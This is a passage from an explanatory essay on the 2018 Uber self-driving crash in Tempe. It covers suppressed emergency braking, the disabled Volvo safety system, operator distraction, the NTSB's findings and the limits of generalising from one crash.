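Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then, it had removed action suppression, allowed the car to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a crash, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. It had also changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system would control the brakes, so Volvo's collision warning and braking could stay on.

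Uber's updated software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. When Uber replayed the crash with a September 2018 version, the software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This result is weak evidence of how the software would perform in other scenes, because engineers had already studied this one.

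Uber removed the suppression in steps, much as a team might promote a rule, first shortening the delay to less than a second and looking for side effects. It reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies, but the tests only went up to 25 mph, and the NTSB doesn't give the mileage or the number of emergencies detected. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 m from 25 mph, compared with 28 m from 44 mph. A slower car can therefore wait longer for clear sensor readings before it has to brake, so the same software might produce more false alarms at the higher speed.

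### Was this shadow mode?

Unlike the software in the carmakers' passive trials described earlier, Uber's software controlled the car's steering and speed. Uber withheld only the software's emergency response. The one-second delay was part of how the live system handled every emergency, rather than a trial period after which Uber would decide whether to enforce a rule.

The design still separated evaluation from enforcement, for the usual reason, fear of false alarms. The software found that a collision was imminent, but that finding did not reach the brakes. The car did what Uber had designed it to do, whereas in the mode-switch faults described earlier, the boundary between evaluation and enforcement failed.

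The danger came from relying on a human supervisor to brake when the software did not. When a person drives during a shadow test, they can brake as they normally would. In Tempe, the person was only supervising, and Uber had also turned off the Volvo braking system that would have supported an ordinary driver of the same car. The NTSB notes that Uber's software was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the Volvo system it replaced.

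This is close to DeKort's objection to tests in which a person supervises the software and must react in time. Before a team leaves a rule unenforced in a live system, it therefore needs to check what will provide the protection instead. Relying on the operator to intervene is an assumption about human performance, which Uber could have tested with the cameras it had in the car.

### Should a withheld decision trigger a warning?

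Templeton accepted that too many false alarms might justify leaving hard braking to a person, but found it odd that the car gave that person no signal. He suggested a sound, a flash of light or a brief touch of the brakes. A false warning is much less dangerous than false emergency braking, because it does not slow the car in front of other traffic.

A warning 1.2 seconds before impact might still have achieved little. If the operator had braked as hard as the car could, the impact speed would have been about 27 mph if she took half a second to react, and about 40 mph, no better than what happened, if she took a full second. These are also the author's estimates, and they leave out the slight slowing for the turn. The longer reaction time may be more realistic, because she was looking down when the software recognised the emergency.

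Volvo's simulated warning, 2.5 seconds before impact, would have been far more useful. The car needed about 22 m to stop from 44.6 mph with full braking, so the operator would have had about 1.3 seconds to react.

Earlier warnings, however, rely on weaker evidence and so produce more false alarms. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. If the software had falsely warned of an emergency on one trip in ten, operators would have heard 5,000 false warnings on this route alone. Many would probably have learned to wait and look before braking, which would have used up the time the warning was meant to save.

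Warnings also make a shadow test weaker evidence, because they change how the driver behaves. The team can still count the rule's first firings, but it can no longer observe how the driver would have reacted without a warning.

Warning the driver during a test loses data on how the driver would have reacted without the warning. That loss matters when an attentive person is driving a car whose normal safety systems still work. A silent test leaves that driver as protected as before, so a team can reasonably choose silence to get cleaner data. The loss matters much less when software is driving and a supervisor is supposed to act on the emergencies that the software won't handle. Uber's operator was not driving, so there was no independent driver's reaction to preserve. Uber should have warned her as soon as the software withheld braking, and tested whether an earlier warning could be accurate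 enough to be worth the extra false alarms.

After the crash, Uber added a camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. The chime does not depend on the software detecting a hazard, so it could have sounded during the many glances away from the road before the crash. It also keeps prompts about particular hazards out of the braking rule's log.

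### Design, distraction and oversight

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. Her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, and she glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. Templeton initially accepted this explanation, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time.

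The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. In *Death By Uber Part 2*, Green disputes a similar conclusion in the Tempe police report. He argues that the police misunderstood research on reaction times and wrongly applied data about ordinary drivers to people who supervise automation. The second objection is also relevant to the NTSB's estimate, which assumes an operator who scans the road as a driver would. Even an operator without a phone might have reacted more slowly after many uneventful trips.

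The NTSB found that withholding braking when a crash was unavoidable and turning off Volvo's system without fully replacing it each increased the risk of testing on public roads. It accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be technically reasonable in a system still under development, but objected that Uber had removed this protection without enough others to make up for it. The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks as a contributing factor, but does not include the design of the braking software.

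About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one, who now had to both watch the road and record unusual events on the tablet. Uber had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, so it had reason to know that distraction was a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of this operator before the crash.

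The NTSB traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management. *What's my role?* (2024) uses the crash to model who is responsible for AI systems. It cites an earlier analysis that found undue pressure to deliver a working system and too much reliance on operators to stay alert for long periods. Other contributing factors, according to the NTSB, were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

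The NTSB's findings do not assign blame or determine legal liability, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The NTSB recommended that Uber complete a formal safety management system and closed that recommendation in April 2024, according to the agency's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. Another developer has acquired Uber's self-driving unit since the crash.

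### How far one crash can be generalised

The crash shows that a system can correctly evaluate a danger, withhold its response as designed, and leave nobody in a position to act, but it does not show how often this happens. One fatal crash in 50,000 trips on the route is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 trips to one in two million. Even that range is unreliable, since the route attracts attention only because someone died there.

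A single crash also cannot show how much each of several simultaneous causes contributed. Different path prediction, an attentive operator or Volvo's braking might each have prevented it, so no single cause fully explains the crash. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) uses the crash to illustrate the conflict between deciding quickly and deciding accurately, and cautions that the case will not generalise to all accidents involving automated vehicles.

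The crash also can't show whether action suppression did more harm than good over all of Uber's driving. That would require knowing how often the delay prevented needless hard braking, how many crashes such braking would have caused, and how often the delay made a real emergency worse. Uber could have collected much of this data by logging every suppression and having people review the recordings.
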